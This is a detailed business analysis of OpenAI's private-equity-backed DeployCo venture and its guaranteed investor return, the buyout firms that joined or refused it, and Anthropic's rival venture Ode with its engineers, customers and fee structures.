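In *More Magic Math from OpenAI*, published on om.co the day of the Reuters report, the technology writer Om Malik asked why OpenAI would guarantee a 17.5% return and concluded that it needed the money. He wrote that private equity was the last large pool of capital OpenAI could still tap, which suggested that it had already tried others. Only about $25 billion of the $110 billion round in February was committed for the near term.

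Malik also thought that the buyout firms were paying the wages of engineers OpenAI could not afford on its own, while believing they were paying for access to OpenAI. In his view, the separate results would then look good in the prospectus, with a line of business revenue to justify a trillion-dollar valuation. He admitted that he might be completely wrong, and that OpenAI might know something outsiders did not.

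The claim about cash is the weakest part of the argument, because OpenAI could have tried to add $4 billion to its February funding round without guaranteeing a return or promising to buy the shares back. The round was still open at the time and reached $122 billion in March (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

Malik was right that much of the money would come later, but at least some has arrived on schedule. On 1 July the Japanese investor SoftBank paid OpenAI $10 billion, the second of three equal instalments, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). That payment was two and a half times what DeployCo's outside investors were investing in total. But SoftBank borrowed all of it, which partly supports Malik's wider worry that OpenAI depends on uncertain future funding.

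A story for a listing is a more plausible motive, since Reuters' sources cited it. But Malik's version goes too far, because OpenAI cannot create revenue by selling its models to DeployCo. Sales between a parent and a subsidiary cancel out when the parent consolidates its accounts, so only sales to outside customers would count. A TPG portfolio company is an outside customer because OpenAI does not control it, so its payments would be revenue.

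The Next Web argued in April that OpenAI offered the guarantee because it wanted distribution rather than capital. On this view, the guarantee is a cost of winning customers, like a sales team or an advertising campaign. OpenAI also had to compete for the buyout firms with Anthropic, which offered no guarantee.

If DeployCo's value did not grow and the return compounded, the guarantee would cost OpenAI about $4.96 billion. DeployCo's partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, so the cost would be about $2.5 million per business. If only a tenth of them became customers, it would be about $25 million per customer, which is a lot to pay for an introduction unless the customers spend heavily for years.

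The guarantee would cost OpenAI nothing if DeployCo did well enough. OpenAI pays the most when the venture fails, which is also when the introductions will have proved least valuable. With an ordinary sales commission, by contrast, the seller pays only for business that arrives.

The guarantee may also weaken the incentive to help DeployCo that the buyout firms were supposed to get from owning a stake. An investor guaranteed 17.5% a year gains little from making DeployCo somewhat more valuable, unless DeployCo's return is already close to exceeding the guarantee. In the example with a 25% cap, a rise in DeployCo's value from $15 billion to $25 billion would earn the investors nothing extra. They would still want their own portfolio companies to benefit from AI, but they could want that without a stake in DeployCo.

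This is the best reason to doubt that the terms were well designed, even if buying distribution was a sensible aim. OpenAI may have had little choice, because some firms doubted the venture's long-term profits and a guarantee was a quick way to reassure them.

The Decoder raised a different objection, that promises like this would further reduce AI companies' already thin profit margins. The guarantee is unlikely to change the margins that investors watch most closely, because a payment to investors is a cost of financing, not of running the service. The payments would leave less for OpenAI's shareholders, but $700 million a year would be less than 2% of revenue at the level OpenAI reached in the autumn.

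### OpenAI's ability to pay

If the five years began when DeployCo launched, the investors can ask for their money in 2031. The value of the guarantee depends on OpenAI's finances at that time, and those finances have already changed a lot since March.

OpenAI was losing a lot of money when it made the offer. The Next Web reported in April that OpenAI expected a loss of about $14 billion in 2026, with annualised revenue approaching $30 billion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, acknowledged in November that growth had been slow in the first half of the year. Growth picked up after the company released its new model GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

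The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported that revenue had risen by nearly 50%. According to Deutscher, the Financial Times put annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of that quarter. This is more than four times the quarterly figure, probably because it is projected from the end of the quarter, when revenue was highest. Sales to businesses had more than doubled in a year, so DeployCo's market was growing quickly.

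OpenAI's listing is taking longer than Malik and Reuters' sources expected. In March, Reuters thought OpenAI might list as early as 2026. On 8 June, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* quoted OpenAI's statement that it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while", because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. By the autumn it was planning to list in 2027. The S-1 will become public before the listing, and it may show what OpenAI promised DeployCo's investors, provided the sum is large enough to matter to buyers of OpenAI's shares.

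Meanwhile, raising money privately became harder. OpenAI had first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By the end of October it had cut the target to about $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). Some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell, and OpenAI expected its largest backers to come from the United Arab Emirates.

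Deutscher reported on 6 November that OpenAI had received $11 billion and could raise up to $9 billion more. Six days later the total had reached $15 billion, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). OpenAI could still find willing investors while AI shares were falling, but it had hoped to raise twice as much.

DeployCo's guarantee is small beside these figures. Even $8.96 billion is less than OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter and about 0.7% of its latest valuation. OpenAI's other obligations are far larger. Deutscher wrote that in July The Information counted more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres. The chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for data centres that OpenAI will use in Ohio. But Dina (2026) explained in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings,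 not OpenAI* that this covers the value of the data centres and not the rent, which OpenAI still has to pay itself.

DeployCo's investors would need the guarantee most if DeployCo did badly, and the most likely causes would also hurt OpenAI. If businesses came to prefer Claude, or found that agents saved them little, OpenAI would lose revenue while still having to pay for chips and data centres. It has not said whether it has set aside money or pledged assets to back the guarantee. Part of the 17.5% may compensate investors for the risk that OpenAI cannot pay.

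## Why some buyout firms joined and others refused

TPG and Brookfield have explained their investments in the most detail, because both have publicly traded shares and answer analysts' questions every quarter. Advent and Bain Capital are private and don't have to. Advent's website carries OpenAI's announcement of DeployCo, but in it OpenAI makes its own case for the venture. The reported reasons for refusing come mainly from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters in March.

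### A protected return

On the day of DeployCo's launch, Brookfield (2026) announced that it would invest $500 million, about an eighth of the total. Its listed private equity company would lead the investment and expected to contribute about $150 million of the $500 million, according to Brookfield Business Corporation's *BBU Earnings Call Transcript Q1 26* (2026). By the end of July, the company's share had fallen to $100 million.

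In Brookfield Business Corporation's *Q2 2026 Results Conference Call & Webcast* (2026), chief financial officer Jaspreet Dehl said the company had passed part of its share on to institutional partners, who were keen to have it. She said the investment came with "a guaranteed return within our targeted range of returns", so an investor has publicly confirmed the guarantee, though not the rate. Her remark also makes it very unlikely that the 17.5% is a single gain over five years. That would be only 3.3% a year, while the company says its net assets per share have grown at a mid-teens annual rate for about a decade.

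An annual return of 17.5%, compounded, turns $100 million into $224 million after five years. The median technology buyout from 2020 to 2022 returned 2.1 times the money invested, according to Bain & Company. If OpenAI can pay what it promised, its offer gave firms a slightly higher return at much less risk.

Dehl said the strategic value of working with OpenAI was the bigger reason to invest, and the figures support this. At 17.5%, the stake would earn $17.5 million in its first year, while the company's businesses earned $587 million in the second quarter alone, before interest, tax and some other costs. In its quarterly results, Brookfield Business Corporation (2026) mentioned both an "attractive contracted return" and access to OpenAI's models and engineers. The institutional partners who took the rest of the stake probably have fewer companies that need engineers, so the return may have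 mattered more to them.

Weil, the law firm that advised Brookfield, put two restructuring partners on its team. Restructuring lawyers normally deal with companies that cannot pay their debts, so they would be well placed to assess what the guarantee is worth if OpenAI runs short of money. Their inclusion may also be routine, since big deals involve many specialists.

TPG often asks for protection of this kind. About two-thirds of the investments in its two latest main buyout funds were partnerships with other companies or purchases of their divisions, according to TPG's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Several came with put rights, which let TPG make its partner buy it out, and some had a minimum return. DeployCo's reported terms, with a guaranteed minimum return and an exit after five years, closely resemble the terms of these deals.

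On TPG's August earnings call (*Q2 2026 Earnings*, 2026), chief executive Jon Winkelried said its investment in DeployCo drew on the firm's record of structuring corporate partnerships. TPG's president, Todd Sisitsky, said such partnerships naturally end with the corporate partner buying the business. He was speaking generally, but OpenAI would be the obvious buyer for TPG's shares in DeployCo.

The money came from three TPG strategies: TPG Capital, its main buyout business; Tech Adjacencies, which already held shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic; and Hybrid Solutions. Winkelried did not say how much each had put in.

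### Help for companies that AI threatens

By May, TPG had rated each of its software companies on "offensive opportunity" (what the company could gain from AI) and "defensive risk" (how badly AI could hurt it). It put the companies facing a material risk in a category called "mitigate". They made up about $960 million (7%) of the $13.7 billion remaining value of TPG VIII, the fund with the most software exposure.

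In August, Sisitsky put the share at about 5% and said TPG had added no new companies to the category. The drop could be good or bad news, because the share also falls when the endangered companies lose value. TPG's private equity holdings gained only about 6% that quarter, too little to explain the drop. Unless the two figures were calculated on different bases, TPG probably sold, wrote down or reclassified some of these companies.

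TPG had reason to be generous because it was judging its own companies while raising a new buyout fund. Even so, Sisitsky counted only 75% of TPG Capital's software exposure as "extremely well positioned", which leaves a quarter he was less sure about. Growth in new bookings at TPG's software companies had also slowed. Bookings rose by more than 20% in the first quarter but only by a mid-teens percentage over the first half, which implies second-quarter growth of roughly 10% if the two quarters were of similar size.

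The sell-off had already led TPG to cut $2.4 billion from the value of TPG Capital's holdings in the first quarter, because similar companies had become cheaper on the stock market. Higher earnings offset half of that.

It is less clear that DeployCo can help the software companies. Winkelried named one TPG company as a DeployCo customer, Conservice, which manages utility bills. TPG's best software example was Boomi, which connects companies' programs. Its AI product builds these connections from a description in plain English, and more than 60% of Boomi's new customers are adopting it. TPG credits the product with over $100 million of recurring revenue and did not mention any help from DeployCo.

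Brookfield has a stronger case for needing outside engineers, because it owns many industrial businesses. Anuj Ranjan, chief executive of Brookfield Business Corporation, said few people could adapt AI to companies with heavy equipment, and that access to them had been very valuable. When an analyst asked for examples of how AI was being used, his colleagues described sensors that help the battery maker Clarios schedule maintenance, and models that choose the best plastic mix at Chemelex, which makes electric heating systems. They did not credit DeployCo with either project, but DeployCo was less than three months old.

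Both firms see engineers as the scarce resource. Winkelried said so in May, and in August Sisitsky described a "tremendous disconnect" between the supply of forward-deployed engineers and the demand for them. This shortage is the most convincing practical reason to join, since any company can buy an AI licence but may have to wait for someone who can install a complicated system. But the argument largely depends on investors getting engineers sooner than other customers, and neither firm told analysts that they do.

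### Judging what to buy next

Buyout firms also need to know what AI will do to companies they have not bought yet. Axios called this a defensive motive, because the firms knew they lacked AI expertise and wanted easy access to it. It also suggested an offensive motive, which was that the firms might be building an AI version of the consultancy McKinsey and could make enormous returns. The offensive motive fits DeployCo poorly, because the return cap limits what investors can earn if the venture is a great success.

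On the August call, Devin Ryan, an analyst at Citizens, asked how far DeployCo could help TPG find new deals and beat other bidders. Sisitsky replied that working with AI companies had taught TPG things it could use when judging a purchase. He said many forecasts for its investment committee already included a large effect from AI. He called this a competitive edge. Winkelried added that good engineers were not enough, and that TPG also knew how to work with managers to reorganise a company.

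The advantage would let a firm pay more for a company. Dehl said Brookfield Business Corporation pays about ten times yearly earnings on average, so a company earning $50 million would cost about $500 million. Suppose one bidder has learned from a similar company that AI could save $5 million a year. That bidder could offer $550 million and still pay ten times the improved earnings, while a bidder without that knowledge might stop at $500 million.

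Neither TPG executive named an acquisition that DeployCo had led to. The closest was Smith + Howard, an accounting firm that TPG bought in July, planning to use AI to find clients and automate routine work. Winkelried presented that deal as an example of TPG's own AI capabilities, separate from DeployCo.

TPG also has to share whatever it learns from DeployCo with other investors that may bid against it, including Advent, Bain Capital, Brookfield and Warburg Pincus. Three consultancies also invested, and Axios thought they might pass what they learned about OpenAI's plans to clients, which could include other buyout firms.

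### An AI strategy for limited partners

Some private equity investors told Reuters that the ventures also reflected pressure from the firms' own investors for a clearer AI strategy, according to the report in Khaleej Times. TPG's calls fit this account. In May, Winkelried said AI was one of the two subjects most on investors' minds, and he discussed it first. TPG was trying to raise more than $50 billion in 2026 and had raised a little over half of that by the end of June.

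Jim Coulter, TPG's executive chairman, predicted in May that the discussion of AI would turn from defence to offence by the end of the year. He thought AI would be "the most positive weapon" private equity had seen in a long time. Three months later, Winkelried called DeployCo a powerful example of TPG pursuing new opportunities created by AI.

A stake in DeployCo quickly gives a buyout firm an AI plan to show its limited partners. The stake comes with a famous name and a contracted return, and the firm can announce it long before any of its companies has saved money. Joining is therefore weak evidence that a firm expected much practical help. Limited partners still had good reason to ask about AI, because it could greatly change the prices at which their funds sell the companies they already own.

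### Thoma Bravo's refusal and other doubts

Thoma Bravo, one of the world's largest software-focused buyout firms, turned down both OpenAI and Anthropic. A person familiar with the decision told Reuters that Orlando Bravo, the managing partner, led the internal discussions. He questioned how profitable the ventures would be in the long term and said that many of the firm's companies were already deploying AI tools. Thoma Bravo declined to comment.

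Two people said that at least two buyout firms declined to join either venture because of concerns about the economics, flexibility and profits. Thoma Bravo may be one of them.

OpenAI's guarantee makes the doubt about profits matter much less to investors. An investor who can leave after five years with a return of 17.5% a year has little need to know whether installing AI will be a good business in the long term, as long as OpenAI can pay. Anthropic offered no such return, so the doubt applies fully to its venture.

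Reuters reported the refusal and the guarantee in the same article, but it is unclear whether Bravo knew of the guarantee when he decided. If he did, a high fixed return was not enough to persuade him. The cap on returns may be one reason he refused, because buyout firms hope for a few very large gains.

The guarantee does not address his point that the companies already use AI. A software company employs its own engineers, who can build a successful AI product, as Boomi's have. Such a company may also have more to fear from OpenAI's engineers than a battery maker does, because they would learn in detail how its product works, and OpenAI sells agents that could one day replace it. A contract can restrict what the engineers pass on, but the owner may still prefer to keep them out.

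Other sceptics told Reuters that large buyout firms could already deal directly with OpenAI and Anthropic without investing in a venture. TPG's experience partly supports them. Ten days before DeployCo's launch, Winkelried said that TPG had very good access to the AI companies' tools and people, and that it helped to have its main private equity team within walking distance of them in San Francisco. But TPG had also bought shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

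The guarantee does not answer the objection that firms would be paying for access they already have, but it makes the objection matter less, because a firm earning 17.5% a year can treat the access as a bonus. Three of Reuters' sources said OpenAI also offered early access to its newest models, which an ordinary customer might not get.

The sceptics also thought that only lead partners would gain much, because the real benefits depended on board seats, equity stakes or other special terms. Four people expected many later investors to take smaller stakes without a board seat. The buyout firms Warburg Pincus and WCAS joined as founding partners, a rank below the lead and co-lead firms in OpenAI's list.

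The guarantee may be the main attraction for these smaller investors. If they have the same terms as TPG, they earn the same percentage regardless of their influence, but they may have little say over what DeployCo builds or whom it serves first. Dehl said Brookfield got the same strategic benefit from $100 million as it would have from $150 million, but Brookfield is a co-lead partner, and a firm with a much smaller stake may be treated differently.

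The guarantee does not give investors more flexibility. Investors in one venture reportedly cannot invest in the other, although Goldman Sachs is in both. The restriction evidently does not cover shares in the AI companies themselves, since TPG still listed Anthropic among its holdings in August. Investors may also have to leave their money in DeployCo for five years.

The companies a firm already owns may explain its decision to join or refuse better than its opinion of the terms does. Thoma Bravo owns software companies with many engineers, while Brookfield owns manufacturers and service businesses that have fewer. TPG owns both kinds and has said more about DeployCo's work at a billing company than at any software maker. Three firms are too few to prove that this explains their decisions.

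### Owners who profit from a supplier

A buyout firm with a stake in DeployCo can profit when its own companies become DeployCo's customers. The Next Web described the strategy as turning buyout firms' portfolios into a "captive distribution channel".

Under American law, a buyout firm owes a duty of loyalty to each fund it manages and must disclose conflicts of interest clearly enough for the fund to give informed consent. Many funds have a committee of limited partners to give that consent. The directors of a portfolio company have a separate duty to that company and all its shareholders, who may include founders and managers with no stake in DeployCo.

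If a controlling owner is on both sides of a contract, a court may examine whether the terms were fair, especially if no independent directors or other shareholders approved them. It is debatable whether a small stake in DeployCo puts a buyout firm on both sides. A careful board would still ask for competing bids and leave the decision to directors who do not work for the owner.

The owner's financial incentive to force a bad purchase is weaker than it may seem. Suppose a fund owns 80% of a company and 5% of DeployCo, and the company pays DeployCo $10 million more than the work is worth. Before tax, the fund loses $8 million through the company and gains at most $500,000 through DeployCo. If DeployCo is doing too poorly to beat the guaranteed return, the fund gains nothing, because it receives the same payment with or without the extra $10 million. The guarantee therefore weakens the firms'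 incentive to exploit their own companies, as well as their incentive to help DeployCo.

The conflict is more serious when different people own the two stakes. Sisitsky said TPG does not normally use a new fund to invest in an older fund's companies. A company in an older fund could therefore overpay DeployCo while a newer fund held the DeployCo shares. The older fund's limited partners would bear the cost, and the newer fund's limited partners would receive any benefit. Winkelried named the strategies that had invested in DeployCo but not the individual funds, so outsiders cannot tell how often this might happen.

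Brookfield could face a similar problem. In the second quarter, Brookfield Business Corporation agreed to take a 25% interest in World Freight Company, which sells cargo space for airlines. In July, Brookfield said it planned to use AI there for quotes, bookings and invoices. If World Freight Company hired DeployCo for that work, the holders of the other 75%, some of whom might own no part of DeployCo, would bear most of the cost of a bad contract.

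A firm may also want things from OpenAI that this calculation leaves out. TPG, for example, owns shares in OpenAI itself, which have no reported return cap, and it can cite a successful project to limited partners when it raises its next fund. These motives could lead a firm to recommend DeployCo too readily even if its stake in the venture earned nothing extra.

Brookfield's public statements describe introductions more than orders to buy. In May it said it expected to use DeployCo across its operating companies, and in July Ranjan spoke of "getting them in front of our portfolio companies". But a chief executive may find it hard to ignore an introduction from the owner who appoints the board. The best evidence that portfolio companies can choose freely would be if they took bids from several suppliers and sometimes turned DeployCo down.

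## Anthropic's rival venture

While OpenAI was in talks with TPG and its partners, Anthropic was negotiating a similar business with other buyout firms. The business, which Anthropic named Ode in July 2026, installs Claude mainly in mid-sized companies. It has $1.5 billion in backing, much less than DeployCo has, and Anthropic owns only a minority stake.

### From the first talks to the announcement

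The Information first reported Anthropic's talks in March, about a week before Reuters reported on OpenAI's. On 17 March, Axios named Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Permira among the firms involved, and said the deal might be more like a joint venture than OpenAI's. The talks had begun several months earlier, before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, so the dispute cannot have prompted them. OpenAI dates its project to December 2025, which makes it hard to tell which company had the idea first.

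Just before the deal became official, The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman would each invest about $300 million and Goldman Sachs about $150 million, according to Stocktwits' summary of the report, *IPO-Bound Anthropic Is Reportedly Teaming Up With Blackstone, Goldman Sachs*. The Next Web also reported $300 million for each of three principal investors, and Axios heard that Anthropic's stake was equal to those of Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman.

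Anthropic and its three partners announced the venture on 4 May, a week before OpenAI launched DeployCo. In their joint press release, they also named Apollo, General Atlantic, Leonard Green, the Singaporean state investor GIC and the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital as backers, but not Permira (Anthropic, 2026).

### What the investors bought

The $1.5 billion committed to the venture is also its effective valuation, according to Axios. If every investor bought the same kind of share at the same price, Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman would own 20% each and Goldman Sachs would own 10%. The other five investors would share the remaining 30%, having committed an average of $90 million each.

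Nobody has published the class of shares. They are probably common equity, because Reuters reported that Anthropic offered no guaranteed return and no report mentions a right to be paid first.

| | DeployCo (OpenAI) | Ode (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | More than $4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Valuation | $10 billion before the investment, $14 billion after | About $1.5 billion after the investment |
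| Control | OpenAI, through a majority stake and, reportedly, super-voting shares (which carry extra votes) | No majority owner; Anthropic is level with the lead investors |
| Type of equity | Preferred, according to Reuters | Probably common |
| Promised return | Reported minimum of 17.5% a year for five years, with a cap | No guarantee or cap reported |
| Lead investors | TPG, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-leads | Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, with Goldman Sachs as a smaller founding partner |
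| Intended customers | The investors' portfolio companies first, then other businesses | Mid-sized companies, inside and outside the investors' portfolios |

The valuations help explain why only DeployCo's investors needed a guarantee against having overpaid. Ode's investors paid only for their share of its cash, so they would have recovered all their money if Ode had shut down on its first day.

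Anthropic apparently received no extra shares for contributing its name and technology, but it still benefits because Ode's customers are likely to become heavy users of Claude.

### Who gains, who loses and who decides

If Ode fails completely, Anthropic loses about $300 million and the other investors lose about $1.2 billion between them. If DeployCo fails, the guarantee leaves OpenAI with most of the loss.

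Ode's investors can also gain more. If Ode's value rose tenfold to $15 billion, Blackstone's $300 million stake would be worth $3 billion. Axios thought both groups of investors might hope to build an AI version of McKinsey, and that hope therefore makes more sense for Ode's investors. But Ode's value would have to grow from $1.5 billion to about $3.4 billion in five years for them to match the 17.5% a year that DeployCo's investors are guaranteed, assuming Ode paid no dividends and issued no new shares.

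Anthropic's interests differ from those of its partners. If a customer spends an extra $1 million on Claude, Anthropic receives all of it as revenue but has to pay for the computing. If Ode makes an extra $1 million of profit from its engineers' work, Anthropic's share is only $200,000. Anthropic could therefore do well even if Ode charged little for its engineers and barely broke even. In that case, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman would gain only through their portfolio companies. OpenAI has a similar incentive at DeployCo, but a weaker one because it owns most of the business.

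According to MarketScale, Ode can use competing AI products where a client needs them, which gives customers some protection. That will probably be the exception, because the founders set Ode up to bring Claude into companies' main operations and Anthropic's engineers work within its teams.

Ode's board and voting rules are not public. If each share carries one vote, any two of the three largest owners would have 40% of the votes and would need support from others. Blackstone seems to have a lot of influence in practice. Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026) reports that some of Ode's executives proposed investing in customers alongside their owners, but Blackstone's teams rejected the idea. The article is a French summary of a November report by The Information. AI agents wrote the summary and no person read it before publication,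 so its details deserve some caution.

Because engineers are scarce, it matters who gets them first. According to Le Fil IA, Ode had several dozen customers by November, about half of them portfolio companies of its investors. At least six belonged to Blackstone.

The owners have evidently not reserved all the engineers for their own portfolio companies. But their portfolios contain only hundreds of companies, a tiny part of the market for mid-sized businesses, so half is still a very large share. Portfolio companies may get priority, or they may simply have been the easiest customers to find.

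Ode also chooses customers for their commitment to AI. MarketScale reported that Ode's ideal customer is a company whose chief executive considers AI one of the top two priorities. Chris Taylor, Ode's chief executive, said its projects were typically the most important change to a product or process the client would make in the next two years. An owner who wants a small project for a reluctant company may therefore have to wait. At DeployCo, OpenAI has enough votes to settle such questions itself, unless its contract gives the investors priority.

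### The exclusivity rule and Goldman Sachs

Axios wrote in March that neither AI company was likely to demand exclusivity. By 5 May, its sources said that shareholders in one venture could not invest in the other. Neither company has published such a rule, so it is unclear how long it lasts or whether a firm could avoid it by investing through a different fund.

The rule would make sense for both AI companies, because an investor in both ventures could compare their prices and plans and would have less reason to recommend one over the other. But no report says the rule applies to customers. A company Blackstone owns could apparently still hire DeployCo, though Blackstone would have a financial reason to prefer Ode.

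The rule also does not appear to cover other competitors. Bain Capital has invested in DeployCo, and its venture capital arm, Bain Capital Ventures, has backed Hyde, a smaller competitor of Ode.

Goldman Sachs is reportedly the exception, with a stake in each venture. Axios suggested that it got both stakes because both AI companies wanted its help managing their stock-market listings. Anthropic's *S-1*, its filing for a listing, names Goldman Sachs as an underwriter, one of the banks that buy the new shares and sell them to investors. This fits Axios's explanation but does not prove it, because Goldman Sachs underwrites many large listings.

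Goldman Sachs also invests on behalf of clients. Marc Nachmann, its head of asset and wealth management, called Anthropic's venture a "compelling investment opportunity for our clients". If different clients own the two stakes, the bank may have found it easier to argue for an exception.

The exclusivity rule limits how much a firm can profit from the rival venture's engineers, but not how much it can profit from the rival's models by owning shares in the AI company itself. TPG owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. A shareholder in Anthropic has a claim on the profits from everything Anthropic sells, including Claude subscriptions unrelated to Ode. TPG would therefore benefit a little if Ode won a customer from DeployCo and that customer went on to use Claude heavily.

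### Ode's engineers and customers

Anthropic's venture had no public name until 15 July, when its founders introduced it as "Ode with Anthropic". Hellman & Friedman (2026) said it was built around Fractional AI, which was already installing AI for businesses when the venture bought it in May. Chris Taylor and Eddie Siegel, who co-founded Fractional AI in 2024, became Ode's chief executive and chief technology officer. The purchase gave the venture a working team within weeks of its announcement.

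By August, Ode's engineering team had about 160 people, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). At $188,000 each, the median salary in job adverts for forward-deployed engineers, their pay would total about $30 million a year, or 2% of the money committed to Ode. Even if Ode pays its senior engineers twice as much, it has more trouble finding them than paying them. In August, Ode also bought its second AI services company, Casper Studios (Millward, 2026, *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*).

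Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, said in October that Ode could not keep up with demand, which was growing almost parabolically, according to *Anthropic进军欧洲咨询业，加速抢食传统IT咨询市场* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. Gray has an interest in saying so, but the shortage is consistent with what TPG and Brookfield told their own investors. Anthropic's response includes a $100 million programme to train 10,000 deployment engineers at its customers and partners by the end of 2027. That is $10,000 per person, which would pay for a course but not for many months of supervised work.

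The intended customers are companies too small to have their own AI engineers. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) mentioned community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems. In its example of a typical project, a small team visits a group of medical practices and asks clinicians and IT staff how they spend their time. The engineers then build tools for tasks such as writing up notes and getting insurers' approval for treatment, and fit them into the software that staff already use.

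Ode's customers have been less varied than this. Le Fil IA reported that about half were in software and business services. These companies probably have more technical staff than a community bank.

Anthropic leaves the largest companies to consultancies such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC, which belong to its Claude Partner Network. Ode joined the same network. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) nevertheless described the venture as a direct competitor to the world's biggest consulting firms. That is partly right, since consultancies also serve mid-sized companies, but dividing the market by size gives Anthropic's partners less to resent than Microsoft's partners had when Microsoft set up Avanade.

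Anthropic is also repeating the model in Europe. In October it agreed to set up a separate company with Hg, a London buyout firm that already had 150 AI specialists working with its portfolio companies. The new company will have offices in London and Berlin and plans to launch by the end of 2026, according to The News International's *Anthropic partners with Hg to launch European AI consultancy* (2026). It will serve Hg's companies and others, mainly in software and office-based industries.

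财联社 reported that Anthropic will fund its share with its own money, while Hg will invest through its funds. HgCapital Trust's *Hg invests in new AI venture alongside Anthropic* said the trust would also invest, on undisclosed terms. Ode's investors evidently did not get an exclusive right to install Claude with Anthropic's backing, at least in Europe.

### Payment by results

Most of Ode's customers pay it a fixed fee to develop and launch a custom tool. They own the finished software and can keep using it or sell it without paying Ode royalties. Le Fil IA reported that this makes Ode more attractive than Anthropic's own engineering team, which tries to keep the software it builds and license it to the customer. Some companies have refused those terms.

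Owning the code makes a customer less dependent on Ode, though switching the tool from Claude to another model would still require new testing.

LogicGate, which makes software for managing risk and compliance, paid Ode a fixed fee of a few million dollars to build an agent that cut the time needed to set up a new client from 120 days to 90 or fewer. The effect of this saving on LogicGate's profits is not public. LogicGate owns the agent and is selling it to other companies, with a public launch planned for the end of November.

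A customer who pays a fixed fee takes the risk that a tool will work but earn them nothing. Ode wants to share that risk by collecting a bonus when a project succeeds. In November, The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that AI companies and buyout firms were still working out how to charge for this kind of work. Fewer than 10% of Ode's customers were paying performance bonuses, according to Le Fil IA.

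The main difficulty is agreeing on what would have happened without the tool. Suppose a division earns $20 million a year and, after Ode's project, earns $23 million. If Ode is due 20% of the improvement, its bonus is $600,000. But if the division would have earned $22 million anyway, Ode added only $1 million and should receive $200,000. Ode therefore negotiates the bonus after the customer has signed, once an exploratory phase has produced enough data to set a baseline.

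Blackstone's teams prefer bonuses tied to a particular division's EBITDA. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax and the gradual write-off of assets, and buyout firms often use it to value companies. If a company is valued at ten times its yearly EBITDA, a lasting $1 million increase in EBITDA adds about $10 million to its price, so its owner can afford a generous bonus.

EBITDA can also overstate the value of Ode's work. Accounting rules often let a company treat custom software as an asset and write off its cost over several years. EBITDA leaves out those write-offs, so a project can hit its target even if the software cost more than it saved.

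Despite Blackstone's preference, all of its companies that use Ode, including the accounting firm Citrin Cooperman, pay fixed fees. A bonus would be awkward to negotiate with Blackstone on both sides, though the fees may be fixed just because these are early contracts.

Hyde has gone further, with nearly half of its contract revenue depending on results, such as meeting car sales targets. It typically sends two engineers for about four weeks and then charges a recurring fee for its platform. Car sales are easy to count, and a four-week project leaves less time for other changes to affect the result. Ode's projects are meant to change a large part of a customer's business, so their effects are harder to isolate.

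## The launch in May 2026: owners, control and changes from the first plan

OpenAI announced DeployCo on 11 May, a week after Anthropic had presented its own venture. In March, Reuters had described a plan with four buyout firms, but DeployCo started with 19 outside partners, including three consultancies that sell the same kind of work. In the announcement, OpenAI said it owned a majority of the company and controlled it, and that DeployCo would have more than $4 billion of initial investment. OpenAI did not give a valuation or the size of anyone's stake, and it named no directors or executives.

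OpenAI said that more than a million businesses had adopted its products, and repeated its February argument that these businesses needed help to use them well. David Trujillo, a partner at TPG, agreed in TPG's *Bloomberg Deals*.

OpenAI called DeployCo a "committed partnership", and its lawyers at Cooley called it a "private-equity backed joint venture" in *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro*. Both labels fit because the outside investors put in money and agreed to work with OpenAI, but OpenAI can outvote them.

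The announcement also describes DeployCo as a standalone business unit that will operate as an extension of OpenAI. OpenAI is keeping its own deployment teams, and customers can work with them, with DeployCo or with both. This may be convenient for customers, but it creates a risk for the outside investors, because OpenAI keeps all the profit from projects its own engineers carry out and has to share the profit from DeployCo's. A contract could settle who gets which customers, but OpenAI has not said whether one exists.

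### The 19 partners

The announcement names 15 of the 19 partners.

| Main business | Partners that OpenAI named |
|---|---|
| Buyout firms | TPG (lead); Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield (co-leads); Warburg Pincus and WCAS |
| Venture capital and other technology investors | B Capital, Emergence Capital and Goanna |
| Banks | BBVA and Goldman Sachs |
| Telecoms | SoftBank Corp. |
| Consultancies and IT-services firms | Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey |

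OpenAI is not one of the 19 investors, since Weil wrote that Brookfield was investing alongside 18 other firms. Two of the four missing investors are named in other sources. The copy of OpenAI's announcement on Advent's website adds Thrive, presumably the venture firm Thrive Capital, which already owned shares in OpenAI. Private Equity Wire's *OpenAI launches $10bn AI deployment venture with PE partners*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, names Dragoneer, another technology investor. The other two are still unknown.

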